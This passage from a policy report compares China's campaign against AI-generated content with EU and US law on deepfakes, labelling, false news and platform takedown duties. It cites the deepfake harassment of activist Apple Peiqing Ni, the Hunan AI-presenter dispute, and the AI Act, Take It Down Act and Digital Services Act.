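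Victims can wait a long time for help where platforms have weaker duties. AI-generated images on X portrayed Apple Peiqing Ni, who founded a Chinese dissident network in Britain, as a promiscuous drug addict. HRIC reports that the police told her to complain to X, and X's automated system found no breach of its rules. X suspended the account only after The Guardian asked about it. The digest describes such attacks on women activists as the work of networks linked to the Chinese state, so stricter policing inside China might not have helped her.

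There is little evidence on how many people in China support the campaign. No opinion poll on it appears to have been published, and a poll would be hard to interpret because some respondents might not want to criticise the government. People did use the complaint channels, and user reports started the AlienChat and Jinhua investigations, but others protested when they lost their AI companions.

A dispute in Hunan is better evidence of what viewers want. A television station there introduced AI-generated news presenters in May 2026, and a public outcry led it to add a notice that people still did the reporting and editing. The viewers evidently cared about knowing who had made the news, which is an argument for labels. The dispute is only weak evidence of whether they also want platforms to delete content such as depictions of Guan Yu with a machine gun.

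### European and American law

The European Union and the United States restrict some content in most of these six categories, but neither has a general ban on false news or a rule against tasteless remakes.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered services and missing labels | The AI Act requires embedded marks and disclosure of deepfakes. Ordinary chatbots need no approval before launch. | There is no general federal rule. Some states, including California, have passed labelling laws. |
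| False news | Mostly lawful, but the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. | Mostly lawful under the First Amendment, with exceptions such as fraud, defamation and some hoaxes. |
| Impersonation | Data protection law, national portrait rights and fraud law apply. | State laws on the use of a person's likeness and fraud law apply. |
| Altered classics and digital swill | Only copyright applies, with an exception for parody. | Only copyright applies, with an exception for fair use. |
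| Violence, sex and harm to minors | Child abuse images are illegal. Countries must make sharing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime by June 2027. | Child abuse images and a narrow class of obscenity are illegal. Federal law also bans publishing intimate deepfakes without consent. |
| Automated manipulation | Consumer law bans fake reviews and hidden advertising. | A federal rule bans fake reviews and the sale of fake followers for commercial use. |

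The AI Act also has a lighter disclosure duty for evidently artistic or satirical works. The creator must still disclose that the work contains a deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it. Such a rule would have better protected the resident who posted gondolas in a flooded underpass.

American law mostly relies on the injured person to sue or on an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission to bring a case. The Take It Down Act of 2025 is an exception. Since May 2026, it has required platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request. The act protects platforms that remove too much in good faith and gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal, so it too encourages platforms to delete when in doubt. But it covers only intimate images, and the process starts with a request from the person shown or someone acting for them.

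Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can report illegal content, and the platform decides what to do. It must give the author its reasons and a free way to complain. An author who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body or a court. This is slower than a Chinese campaign, and a fake advertisement may do its damage before the process ends.

European governments can also act against a source without a trial, as they did when they banned the pro-Russia outlets in 2022. One of these, RT France, challenged the ban at the EU's General Court, which ruled against it within five months and published its reasons.
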